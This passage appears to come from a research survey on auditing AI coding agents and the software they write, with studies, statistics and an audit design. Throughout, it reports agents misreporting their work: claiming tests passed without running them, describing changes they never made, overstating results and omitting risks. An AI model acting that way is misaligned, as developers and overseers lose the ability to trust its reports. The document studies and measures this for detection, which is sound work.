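AI now also helps to write bug reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) compared reports from the same open-source projects in the same quarter and rated 50.7% of those with AI involvement as high quality, against 33.8% of the others. It judged quality by whether a report contained enough information, and assessed separately whether the maintainers confirmed the bug. A filter that favours well-documented incidents may therefore favour reports that an AI helped to write, whether or not they are more accurate.

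Changes over time are hard to interpret as well. The number of labelled incidents roughly doubled between June and July 2025, which may only mean that more people had started using the tools. Cases in which an agent loses track of the project or of earlier instructions fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that newer models with longer memories may explain the fall, but they can't confirm this because many reports don't include the model version.

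## Checking what coding agents say about their own work

Issue trackers include an agent's false report only if a developer noticed it and complained. To find out how often agents' reports are wrong, researchers also have to check the reports that nobody questioned.

### Reports and displays

An agent's report to the developer can be false while the software's own displays are true, or the other way round, as the shopping app with promo codes shows:

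| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **True display** | The discount works, and the agent reports that it works | The discount works, but the agent also claims to have tested it, and it ran no tests |
| **False display** | The app shows "Discount applied!" without changing the total, and the agent reports that the total does not change yet | The app shows the same message, and the agent reports that promo codes work |

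An agent's false report and an app's misleading output have to be corrected separately. If the agent withdraws its claim about the tests, the app still shows customers the false discount message, and those customers never read the agent's report.

Displays and reports also need different evidence. Anyone can check a display by using the app and comparing the message with the result. A report often describes something that is no longer visible, such as whether a test ran an hour ago, so checking it requires a record of the agent's commands. The version of the software also matters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that sent a repair to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version.

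### Fact-checking one project

Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, examined an unusually complete record of the development of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python tool that analyses Apple's compiled programs to work out the format of the messages they exchange. Claude models wrote all of its code and tests over several weeks. The record includes 210 commits and the transcripts of 25 sessions, in which the user gave 678 instructions.

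Leith checked the agent's responses in four steps:

1. **Split.** The language model GPT-5.6 Sol divided the 678 responses into 9,967 statements. Leith kept the 6,818 that appeared in a concluding paragraph, in bold or in a summary table, because readers would probably pay most attention to them.
2. **Classify.** GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each sorted the statements into four types that evidence can settle, plus an unscored group for opinions, questions and plans. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80.
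3. **Gather evidence.** A program collected evidence by rerunning code, searching files and tracing their history. Claude Sonnet 5 could then look for more, and repeated this until it found nothing new. About 60% of the statements needed no extra round.
4. **Give a verdict.** Both models scored each statement against the evidence. If the evidence could not settle it, the statement dropped out of the results.

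In one response, for example, the agent told the user that four small functions ran "millions of times". The same session contained the evidence to check this claim. Thirty-three seconds earlier, the agent had counted the calls and found 296,681 for the busiest of the four, so the verdict was that the evidence contradicted the statement.

The four types need different evidence:

| Type | What the agent states | Example | What settles it |
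|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | One fact about one thing | All 1,174 tests passed | The code as it stood at the time |
| Explanation of mechanism | How existing code works | A certain correction runs whenever the program has labelled a field as an "enum" | The code as it stood at the time |
| Diagnosis | Why something went wrong | A search picked up the wrong data because it ran past the end of one function into the next | Whether a repair aimed at that cause solved the problem |
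| Proposed fix | A change to the code | Assign the data by block of code instead | Whether the change went in, worked and survived in a later version |

An agent can make a wrong diagnosis alongside a different kind of false report. In one session, the user could not find a file that the agent had mentioned. The agent said the file was in its separate workspace, then ran the same command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. Pointing the user to the file was misleading output because it implied that the agent had created it, while the explanation about the workspace was only a wrong diagnosis.

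### Accuracy by type of claim

The two models gave very similar results for the roughly 3,900 statements in the scored sample:

| Type | Accurate, scored by Claude | Accurate, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | 94.3% (2,321 of 2,461) | 94.4% (2,305 of 2,443) |
| Explanation of mechanism | 91.1% (381 of 418) | 89.5% (376 of 420) |
| Diagnosis | 89.3% (275 of 308) | 90.5% (275 of 304) |
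| Proposed fix | 79.4% (565 of 712) | 79.8% (566 of 709) |

Claims about checkable facts were the most reliable. One scorer rated explanations more reliable than diagnoses and the other rated them less reliable, so the small gap between explanations and diagnoses means little.

The figure for proposed fixes is low mainly because proposals that the user declined were counted as inaccurate. Claude scored 147 of the 712 proposals as inaccurate, 107 of them only because the user had declined them. People decline sound proposals for many reasons, such as cost or risk. Without those 107, 565 of 605 proposals were accurate, or 93.4%. The same adjustment to the other model's scores gives 92.2%.

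The adjusted figures may make the agent look slightly better than it should, since users also decline proposals that are wrong. The agent once suggested raising a limit on how far Extractor scanned, saying this would recover missing values. The user asked for a test first, and raising the limit from 1,000 instructions to 30,000 recovered nothing because the fault was elsewhere. If a user declined a proposal like this, the adjustment would remove a false claim from the count.

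### Why so many responses contain an error

Excluding proposed fixes, Claude marked 23.0% of responses as containing at least one inaccurate statement, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked 21.6%. Including proposed fixes raises both figures to 29.5%.

These rates are much higher than the error rate for single statements because a response usually makes several. By Claude's scoring, 210 of the 3,187 facts, explanations and diagnoses were wrong, or 6.6%. If every statement had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a response with four statements would be:

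1 − (1 − 0.066)⁴ = 0.24

With ten statements it would be about 49%. Real errors are not independent, and about 8% of responses had two or more.

The true share of responses with any error is probably higher than Leith's figures, because Leith did not score the 3,149 less prominent statements, and some of those must be wrong too.

Leith's four types classify statements by how a checker would verify them, so each type can include both misleading output, such as a false "all tests pass", and statements that are only wrong, such as an exaggerated count of function calls. The figures therefore don't measure the rate of misleading reports.

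### Errors in the code itself

Leith also measured how often the agent's code was wrong before it reached a commit. When an agent writes a bug, sees a test fail and repairs the code before committing, the transcript records the failed test, but the commit history contains only the repaired version.

A program searched the transcripts for failed test runs that were followed by an edit and then a successful run of at least some of the same tests. In some of these cases, the agent had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore read each case to separate real errors from deliberate ones. A person then checked every case it had labelled a defect and found two mistakes.

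Of 105 occasions on which the agent produced code and tested it, 15 (14.3%) involved a real error:

- In eight, the new test was wrong.
- In four, the tool's own logic was wrong.
- In three, the agent had changed the code correctly but had not updated the tests that depended on it.

The rate for the tool's own logic was therefore only 3.8%. This is a rough estimate because it is based on four cases. Leith had also lost some transcripts because the coding tool deletes them after 30 days by default.

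The 14.3% and 22% rates measure different things, so they don't show that Claude codes more reliably than it reports. One coding occasion might involve a single changed line or several hundred, and one response might contain a single statement or dozens. Code errors counted only if the agent's own tests caught them, so a bug that no test covered counted as a success. If those tests missed half of the errors in the tool's logic, the true rate would be twice the measured one. By contrast, two models checked the statements by searching the whole project for contrary evidence, some of which came from later sessions.

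The agent had corrected all 15 code errors before committing anything, but the false statements had already reached the user.

### Whether a language model can do the checking

Both of Leith's scorers are language models, and one, Claude, belongs to the same family as the agent. The other model's totals were almost identical, so Claude did not noticeably favour the agent's statements. However, Leith revised the scoring rules after reviewing cases where the two models differed, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

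A human check is better evidence. A researcher reviewed 400 verdicts, half of them unfavourable to the agent, and agreed with 93.3% to 98.2% of them, depending on the type of claim. Adopting the researcher's verdicts would have changed each accuracy figure by less than one percentage point.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, got a much worse result from a similar idea. They used a smaller Claude model to judge whether the actions in a session supported the agent's claims, then checked 99 of the claims by hand. They found support for only 36% of those claims, compared with the model's 67% (kappa = 0.19). In one unsupported case, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text but not running any tests.

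The difference is probably due in part to the evidence available. Leith's scorers could rerun code and read the whole project, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model was given only a list of possible actions. It also judged only the claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, which were presumably harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Telling a model which kinds of false claim to look for also helps it find them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* tested a checker that does this with GPT-6 Astra. The checker found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. The same model found 60%, and raised more false alarms, when it was simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

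### Other projects

Leith's figures come from one project, Extractor, and may not hold for others. Extractor's 1,467 tests gave the agent plenty of accurate results to report. About a quarter of the user's requests were questions about the project, and answers to such questions tend to contain checkable facts. A user who asked mostly for repairs would get a different mix of statements. Other models may also be more or less accurate than the Claude models of mid-2026.

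The nearest comparison is again *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

That is well above Leith's 22%, but the standard is stricter because a claim that goes beyond the evidence counts as unfaithful even if it later turns out to be true. The sample also contains only reports of work, whereas Leith included answers to ordinary questions.

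Many unfaithful reports describe real work but overstate what it achieved. A separate set contains 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it froze on the next attempt. The agent could truthfully have reported that the test passed and that it had not yet tried the plugin in the real program.

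### Pull requests that describe changes nobody made

Pull requests offer a simpler test, because the description and the changed code sit side by side. Gong and colleagues, whose 432 hand-sorted mismatches appeared earlier, began with 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They used a formula to estimate how well each description fitted the code:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

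Each part runs from 0 to 1. Scope compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. File types measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

If an agent claims to have added tests but changed no test file, the file-type part of the score can fall to zero. The total then cannot exceed 0.60, so the formula flags the pull request. But if an agent claims to have fixed a login bug and edits the right kind of file, its pull request can score well even if the bug is still there.

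The formula flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To test it, two people labelled 600 pull requests. In that sample, about 74% of the pull requests the formula flagged were real mismatches, and it found 55% of the mismatches they had identified. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true number of mismatches would be about 550, or 2.4%. They may not hold, because the researchers selected the 600 partly by score.

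In 45.4% of the 432 mismatches, the most common type, the agent claimed changes it had not made. The share of pull requests that the formula flagged varied greatly between agents, at 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. Claims of this type accounted for 74% of Copilot's mismatches.

Some of these descriptions may have been plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for pull requests with no changed code, and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a pull request before doing the work and then stops, the description covers changes that do not exist. This can mislead a reviewer unless the description is clearly marked as a plan.

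### Claims about what the code achieves

An agent's description of its work can match the code and still be wrong about the code's effect. If an agent writes that it has made a program faster by storing results for reuse, a reviewer can see the new storage code but can't tell from reading it whether the program is faster.

*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast code ran before and after 82 pull requests in which agents claimed to have improved performance. In 32 cases the new version was at least 5% faster, in 28 there was no clear change, and in 22 it was slower. An AI agent wrote the test programs without seeing the claims, so some may not have tested the uses that the changes were meant to speed up.

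Sehgal and colleagues also checked the explanations agents gave. In a photo application, an agent claimed to have sped up the program by loading pictures only as needed. The program did run 12% faster in this test, but it read about two and a half times as much data as before, so the explanation was probably false.

Passing tests often don't support a coding agent's claims about its work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that developers had already accepted and found that 18 delivered the improvement. The fixes' own tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed without the fix.

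### What claim-by-claim checking leaves out

Every method so far starts from something the agent stated, so none can find a problem the agent left out. For example, an agent might make five true statements about a repair and omit the most important risk.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents leave out of their reports by turning the facts of 37 coding tasks into 4,799 questions. A language model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it read the full record of the work, but only 52.0% when it read just the agent's reports. In one task, the agent found that some users would see a server error after changing their password on another device, but its reports did not explain this.

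A report has to leave out most of what the agent did. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them. But Xu and colleagues still found a gap of 36 points on questions that two language models both judged relevant to supervising the work, so not all the missing facts were trivial.

### Belief and cause

Comparing a claim with the record does not show whether anyone believed the claim. Developers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests that Gong and colleagues' formula flagged, compared with 80.0% of the others. They may have noticed the false descriptions, or they may have rejected the pull requests because the work was missing. Copilot wrote 234 of the flagged pull requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of these 234.

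Logs often do not show why an agent made a false claim. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's behaviour. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of these episodes, and in about half of those cases the cause was not clear from the log.

Errors in agents' reports tend to favour the agent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, the evidence did not support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Strategic lying would produce this pattern, but so would carelessness, since an agent that never checks its work won't find failures to report.

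Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found signs of another possible cause. When agents departed from their stated plans, the order of events in their reports tended to be closer to the plan than to what they had actually done. An agent that writes its report partly from its plan could claim a step it never took without meaning to mislead the developer. The measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims and because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

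## What an audit can and cannot establish

Estimates of how often coding agents misdescribe their work range from under 2% to more than a third. Gong and colleagues' formula flagged 1.7% of pull requests. Leith found errors in about 7% of an agent's statements and 22% of its responses, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports. These results may all be right, because they are percentages of different things.

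### Comparing the evidence

The table compares five ways of looking for defects. Mehta ran tests, Parris scanned source code, Vir and colleagues used finished apps, Al Hasan and Biswas collected developers' reports, and Leith checked an agent's statements.

| Evidence | Unit | Oracle | Denominator | Classes it can reveal | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run or task | The project's tests | All runs or tasks | Broken and missing | Behaviour that no test covers |
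| Source scanning | Finding or file | A fixed rule | Files scanned | None directly, only code that may lead to any of them | What happens when the code runs |
| Use of the finished app | Distinct failure | Expectations written in advance | App versions inspected | All three | Screens and inputs that nobody tries |
| Developers' reports | Incident | The developer's account | Issues filed, not uses of the tool | Mostly false reports to developers and serious breakage | Defects that nobody noticed or reported |
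| Checks of agents' reports | Statement or response | Code, project history and session records | Statements that evidence can settle | Misleading reports to developers | Whatever the agent left out |

The methods all indicate that a submitted patch, a success message and an agent's report are weaker evidence of working software than they appear. Scanners and security auditors work quite differently, but both have found swallowed exceptions.

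Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the units. Mehta's 44% success rate for GPT-5 counts single runs. If one success in three runs is enough, GPT-5 succeeds on 58% of tasks. Comparing that 58% with Gemini's 50% of single runs would rank GPT-5 higher, although Gemini did better on single runs.

The mix of defect classes found also depends on the method, because studies of failed functions and collections of developers' complaints each leave out most of what the other covers.

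### Agreement and accuracy

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what it is supposed to measure. Mehta borrows this distinction from psychological testing to describe agents that submit a wrong patch on every run. The distinction also applies to the people who classify defects, and kappa measures only their reliability.

Suppose an app has 100 features, 20 of which mislead users. Ten of these show a false message that anyone can check on the same screen. The other ten show "Saved" but lose the data when the user reloads the page. If two raters never reload a page, both will flag the same ten features and pass the same 90. Their kappa will be 1, although both missed half of the misleading features.

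Raters who share the same habits can agree and still be wrong, and adding a third rater with those habits would not help. Training raters together, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, makes the definitions clearer but can also pass on the trainer's blind spots. Disagreement does not establish who is right either, as when Parris's scanner and a language model produced different results.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when a class is rare. In this invented example, two raters disagree on only four features out of 100:

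| | Rater 2: misleading | Rater 2: not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: misleading | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 1: not misleading | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 96% of the features, but chance alone would produce 94% agreement because both pass nearly every feature. Kappa is therefore only 0.31. If half of the features were misleading and the raters still agreed on 96%, kappa would be 0.92.

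The low value reflects a real problem. The raters agreed on only one of the five features that at least one of them flagged. Some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient for such cases. It handles unequal categories better and is used in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026). For the table above it gives 0.96, which would hide the raters' disagreement about the rare class, so it is safer to publish the table itself.

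### Estimating the true rate

Auditors miss some defects and raise some false alarms, so the share of features they flag usually differs from the share that are defective. Suppose a company's AI-written apps have 1,000 features and 100 of them mislead users. The auditors catch 40% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the other 900:

| | Misleading | Not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 18 | 58 |
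| Not flagged | 60 | 882 | 942 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The auditors report 58 features, or 5.8%, and are right about 40 of them. The true rate is 10%. If they know their own error rates, they can work backwards from the share they flagged, which consists of real findings and false alarms:

flagged share = 0.40 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (0.058 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.10

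Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for use in medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers.

The auditors cannot tell from their own findings that they catch 40% of misleading features. Reviewing the 58 features they flagged would show that 40 are misleading, but it would not reveal the 60 they missed. Estimating the catch rate requires a separate, more carefully labelled sample that includes features the auditors passed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise estimates both error rates from a separately labelled set. Guessing the catch rate is not good enough, because the same 58 findings would imply that 5% of features are misleading if the auditors caught 80% of the misleading ones, and 21% if they caught 20%.

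A small labelled sample leaves much of this uncertainty unresolved. A random sample of 200 features would contain about 20 misleading ones. If the auditors had caught 8 of those 20, the 95% range for their catch rate would run from 22% to 61%. That range alone would put the true rate of misleading features anywhere between about 6% and 19%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labelled cases per group were too few to estimate the corrected rate precisely.

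The labelled sample must also resemble the software under audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. Some of the 65,704 pairs in the full set came from two human reviewers, but none of the labelled pairs did, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for pairs from two humans. Auditors who measure their error rates on small shopping apps and then apply them to payroll software make a similar assumption.

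The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the auditors flagged only 10 of the 1,000 features, the estimate would be −2.6%, because false alarms alone should have produced about 20 flags. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists negative estimates as a limitation of the method. If auditors flag misleading features hardly more often than sound ones, the formula's denominator is close to zero. The estimate then becomes unstable and its range can widen sharply, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

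### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no defects in 300 randomly chosen features is still compatible with a defect rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, by the rule of three, if an audit finds no defects in n randomly chosen features, the 95% upper confidence limit on the defect rate is about 3/n.

The rule assumes that auditors recognise every defect they meet. If they catch only 40% of defects, the upper limit rises from 1% to 2.5%. The rule also assumes that the cases are random and unrelated. Three hundred features from one app may all depend on the same few lines of code, and they provide little information about other apps.

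The prevalence correction cannot be used with a check that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate's catch rate and false-alarm rate were both zero, so the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so a clean result gave almost no information about the quality of the conversations.

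### Language models as classifiers

Sorting defects by hand is slow. According to Nakashima and colleagues, one team spent 328 person-hours building two taxonomies from 687 errors in AI-written code. Language models can do this kind of work in minutes or hours, but their speed may make their labels seem much more dependable than they are.

*AutoEmpirical* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 684 reports of software faults that experts had already classified, giving the models a finished taxonomy to use. The best model chose the right root cause for 49% of the reports. The reports often lacked the relevant code, so some causes may have been impossible to determine. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

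In a separate step, the models had to pick out reports of real faults, and about 70% of their picks were correct. But Yu and colleagues had chosen the sample so that half of the reports described real faults. With the same error rates, about 37% of the models' picks would be correct on an issue tracker where only one report in five describes a real fault. A classifier's precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor estimate of its precision in an audit where the defect is rare.

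Nakashima and colleagues asked three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, to independently apply taxonomies to the same cases. For errors in AI-written code, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the taxonomy and its level of detail. For a collection of issues sorted by topic, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, probably because the words in an issue often match the name of its topic, whereas classifying a coding error usually requires inferring what went wrong.

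These figures measure agreement between models, not whether the models chose the right category. The study also excluded taxonomies that allow several labels per case, which an auditor needs to classify a feature that is both missing and misleading.

Language models can also write the taxonomy. In tests by Nakashima and colleagues, one method produced taxonomies that scored about as well as human ones on qualities such as clarity and lack of overlap. Language models gave those scores, though human evaluators broadly agreed with them on a subset. The method sometimes made far too many categories, and for one collection it made more than three times as many as the human taxonomy had. A taxonomy can also score well on these qualities and still omit the distinction an auditor cares about.

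The grading of the ordering agent shows how defects can be misfiled when a grading scheme has no category for them. A language model graded each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's tone of voice and personalised its replies. Across 220 conversations, the model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. A keyword search suggested that 114 of these described problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart, and the model had filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often detected the defects but had no suitable category for them. An audit with no category for misleading output could hide false success messages under unrelated categories in the same way.

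Models may also rely on the code to decide what the code should do. In Vir and colleagues' copy of an Amazon-like shop, one model noticed that some products lacked a limit on order quantities, but dismissed the fault because a comment in the code seemed to make the limit specific to one product. When the researchers had models first write down what they expected of the shop, Claude found six of its seven faults instead of five, DeepSeek five instead of three, and Gemini four instead of three. Seven faults are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

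### When two models agree

Auditors who distrust one language model's labels may get labels from a second model and keep those on which both agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose two models each wrongly label 10% of features as misleading or not misleading. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the features and both right about 81%, so the labels they agree on will be wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong about 6% of the features and both right about 86%. The labels they agree on will then be wrong 6.6% of the time, which is not much better than one model's 10% error rate.

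The 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

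effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A group of ten judges, built from five smaller models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The correlations could differ for software defects.

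Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlations between models from the same developer, so mixing developers might still help somewhat. Leading models shared far fewer errors with the smaller open models, but adding those weaker models did not always improve the accuracy of the majority vote.

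Even different kinds of automated judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels, possibly because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Human labels can therefore be questionable too, but they are a better check than another model because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the model being checked. Leith's human check is useful for this reason and because it covered clean verdicts as well as unfavourable ones.

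### What stronger claims would need

A count of defects cannot show that AI caused them, though this is one of the conclusions people often draw from an audit. To show that using AI raises the defect rate, researchers need to know how the same work would have turned out without it. Parris's matched files do not show this, since the AI and human files may do different jobs. A better experiment would randomly assign feature requests to developers working with or without an agent, then have auditors check the results without knowing which ones were produced with an agent.

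For a single defect, a record of the work is more useful than a comparison of rates. Leith built a tool that traces a block of code back to the commit that introduced it, usually even after the code has moved to another file. The session record can then show whether the agent made a mistake or did what the user asked.

Showing that training on human feedback caused a pattern such as swallowed exceptions is harder still, because a model could also learn the pattern by imitating human code. Parris's before-and-after comparison would help separate the two causes. Training two copies of one model identically, except that only one copy's reward penalises crashes more heavily than quiet failures, would give stronger evidence.

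Hossain and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on a different question. They trained three open models as judges with reinforcement learning and compared them with the untrained versions. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training did not reproduce the strong correlation between leading models. Without the experiment, someone could easily have attributed the shared errors to training.

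Misleading output is also weak evidence that the system intended to mislead, even when a statement contradicts what the agent has just seen. Soon after the agent in Leith's project made its false "millions of times" claim, it wrote the correct counts into a report file, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide them.

To test for intent, researchers could give an agent the same failing task many times and change only whether it expects someone to check the result. If the agent had the correct information each time but made more false reports when it expected no check, carelessness alone would be a less convincing explanation. The researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations than intent, such as the agent testing its work more thoroughly when a check is mentioned. They would also have to define intent for a language model.

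A clean audit does not show that software is safe. Parris's scanner found nothing in four parts of the largest enterprise system, including its database layer. This suggests that the scanner does not flag everything, but Parris warns that a pass means only that it found none of the patterns its current rules target. Even a low defect rate may not be reassuring. If 1% of features are defective and the defects are independent, an app with 100 features has a 63% chance of containing at least one defective feature.

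A claim of safety also depends on what the defects could do. It would need a list of the ways the software could cause harm, tests aimed at each, and evidence that those tests catch the relevant defects. The tests would need repeating after any significant change.

### A design for an audit

Suppose a company wants to know what share of the features in its 60 AI-written apps mislead their users. It could proceed as follows:

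1. Freeze the current version of every app and list its features, counting each behaviour that a user would ask for by name. Draw 600 features at random from the whole list, without favouring those that have attracted complaints.
2. Ask someone who has not seen the apps to write down what each sampled feature should do, using the original requests. Include what should happen after a reload and when the server is unavailable, and mark anything the requests do not settle as undecided.
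3. Try each feature under those conditions. Save the screen, the stored data and the agent's report to the developer.
4. Label the function as working, broken or missing, and separately label the output as true, uninformative or false. Give the agent's report its own label, since it has a different audience.
5. Have two people independently relabel part of the sample, including features that passed. They should not see the earlier labels or know whether a person or an AI wrote the code.
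6. Add known defects of each class to copies of some apps and mix these copies in with the others. Record how many the original auditors and the two reviewers catch, but leave them out of the company's defect rate.

The relabelling in step 5 is used to estimate how many defects the audit missed. Suppose the original auditors flag 35 of the 600 features as misleading. The two reviewers examine all 35, along with 200 chosen at random from the other 565. They confirm 24 of the flagged features and find 13 misleading ones among the 200. At that rate, the auditors probably missed about 37 misleading features (13/200 × 565). The estimated total is then 61 misleading features (24 + 37), or about 10% of the sample, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 14%.

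The reviewers labelled features from the apps under audit, so this calculation does not need error rates from other software. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* recommends the prevalence correction only when the target cases cannot be labelled directly or labelling them would be too expensive.

The estimate still depends on the reviewers being right, so they should also receive the seeded defects. If neither of them reloads a page, they may agree perfectly and still miss every seeded defect that loses data on reload. The company would then know that its estimate is too low for such defects.

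The seeded defects need to include misleading output as well as broken functions. Vir and colleagues added faults such as missing branches and values from the wrong source, all of which changed what the app did. To test for misleading output separately, the company should also add false claims to features that work, such as an "Encrypted" notice on an unencrypted backup. Some copies should contain harmless code that looks suspicious, so that the company can measure false alarms.

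Thirty seeded defects per class would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the auditors caught 12 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval would be 25% to 58%. Seeded defects may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so they are better for finding what kinds of defects auditors miss than for correcting the overall defect rate.

The range of 8% to 14% was calculated as if the 600 features were unrelated, but features in the same app often share code and faults. To allow for this, the company can draw 60 apps at random from its own 60, allowing the same app to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the rate. Repeating this many times gives a new range, which will be wider if the misleading features are concentrated in a few apps. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers in the same way.
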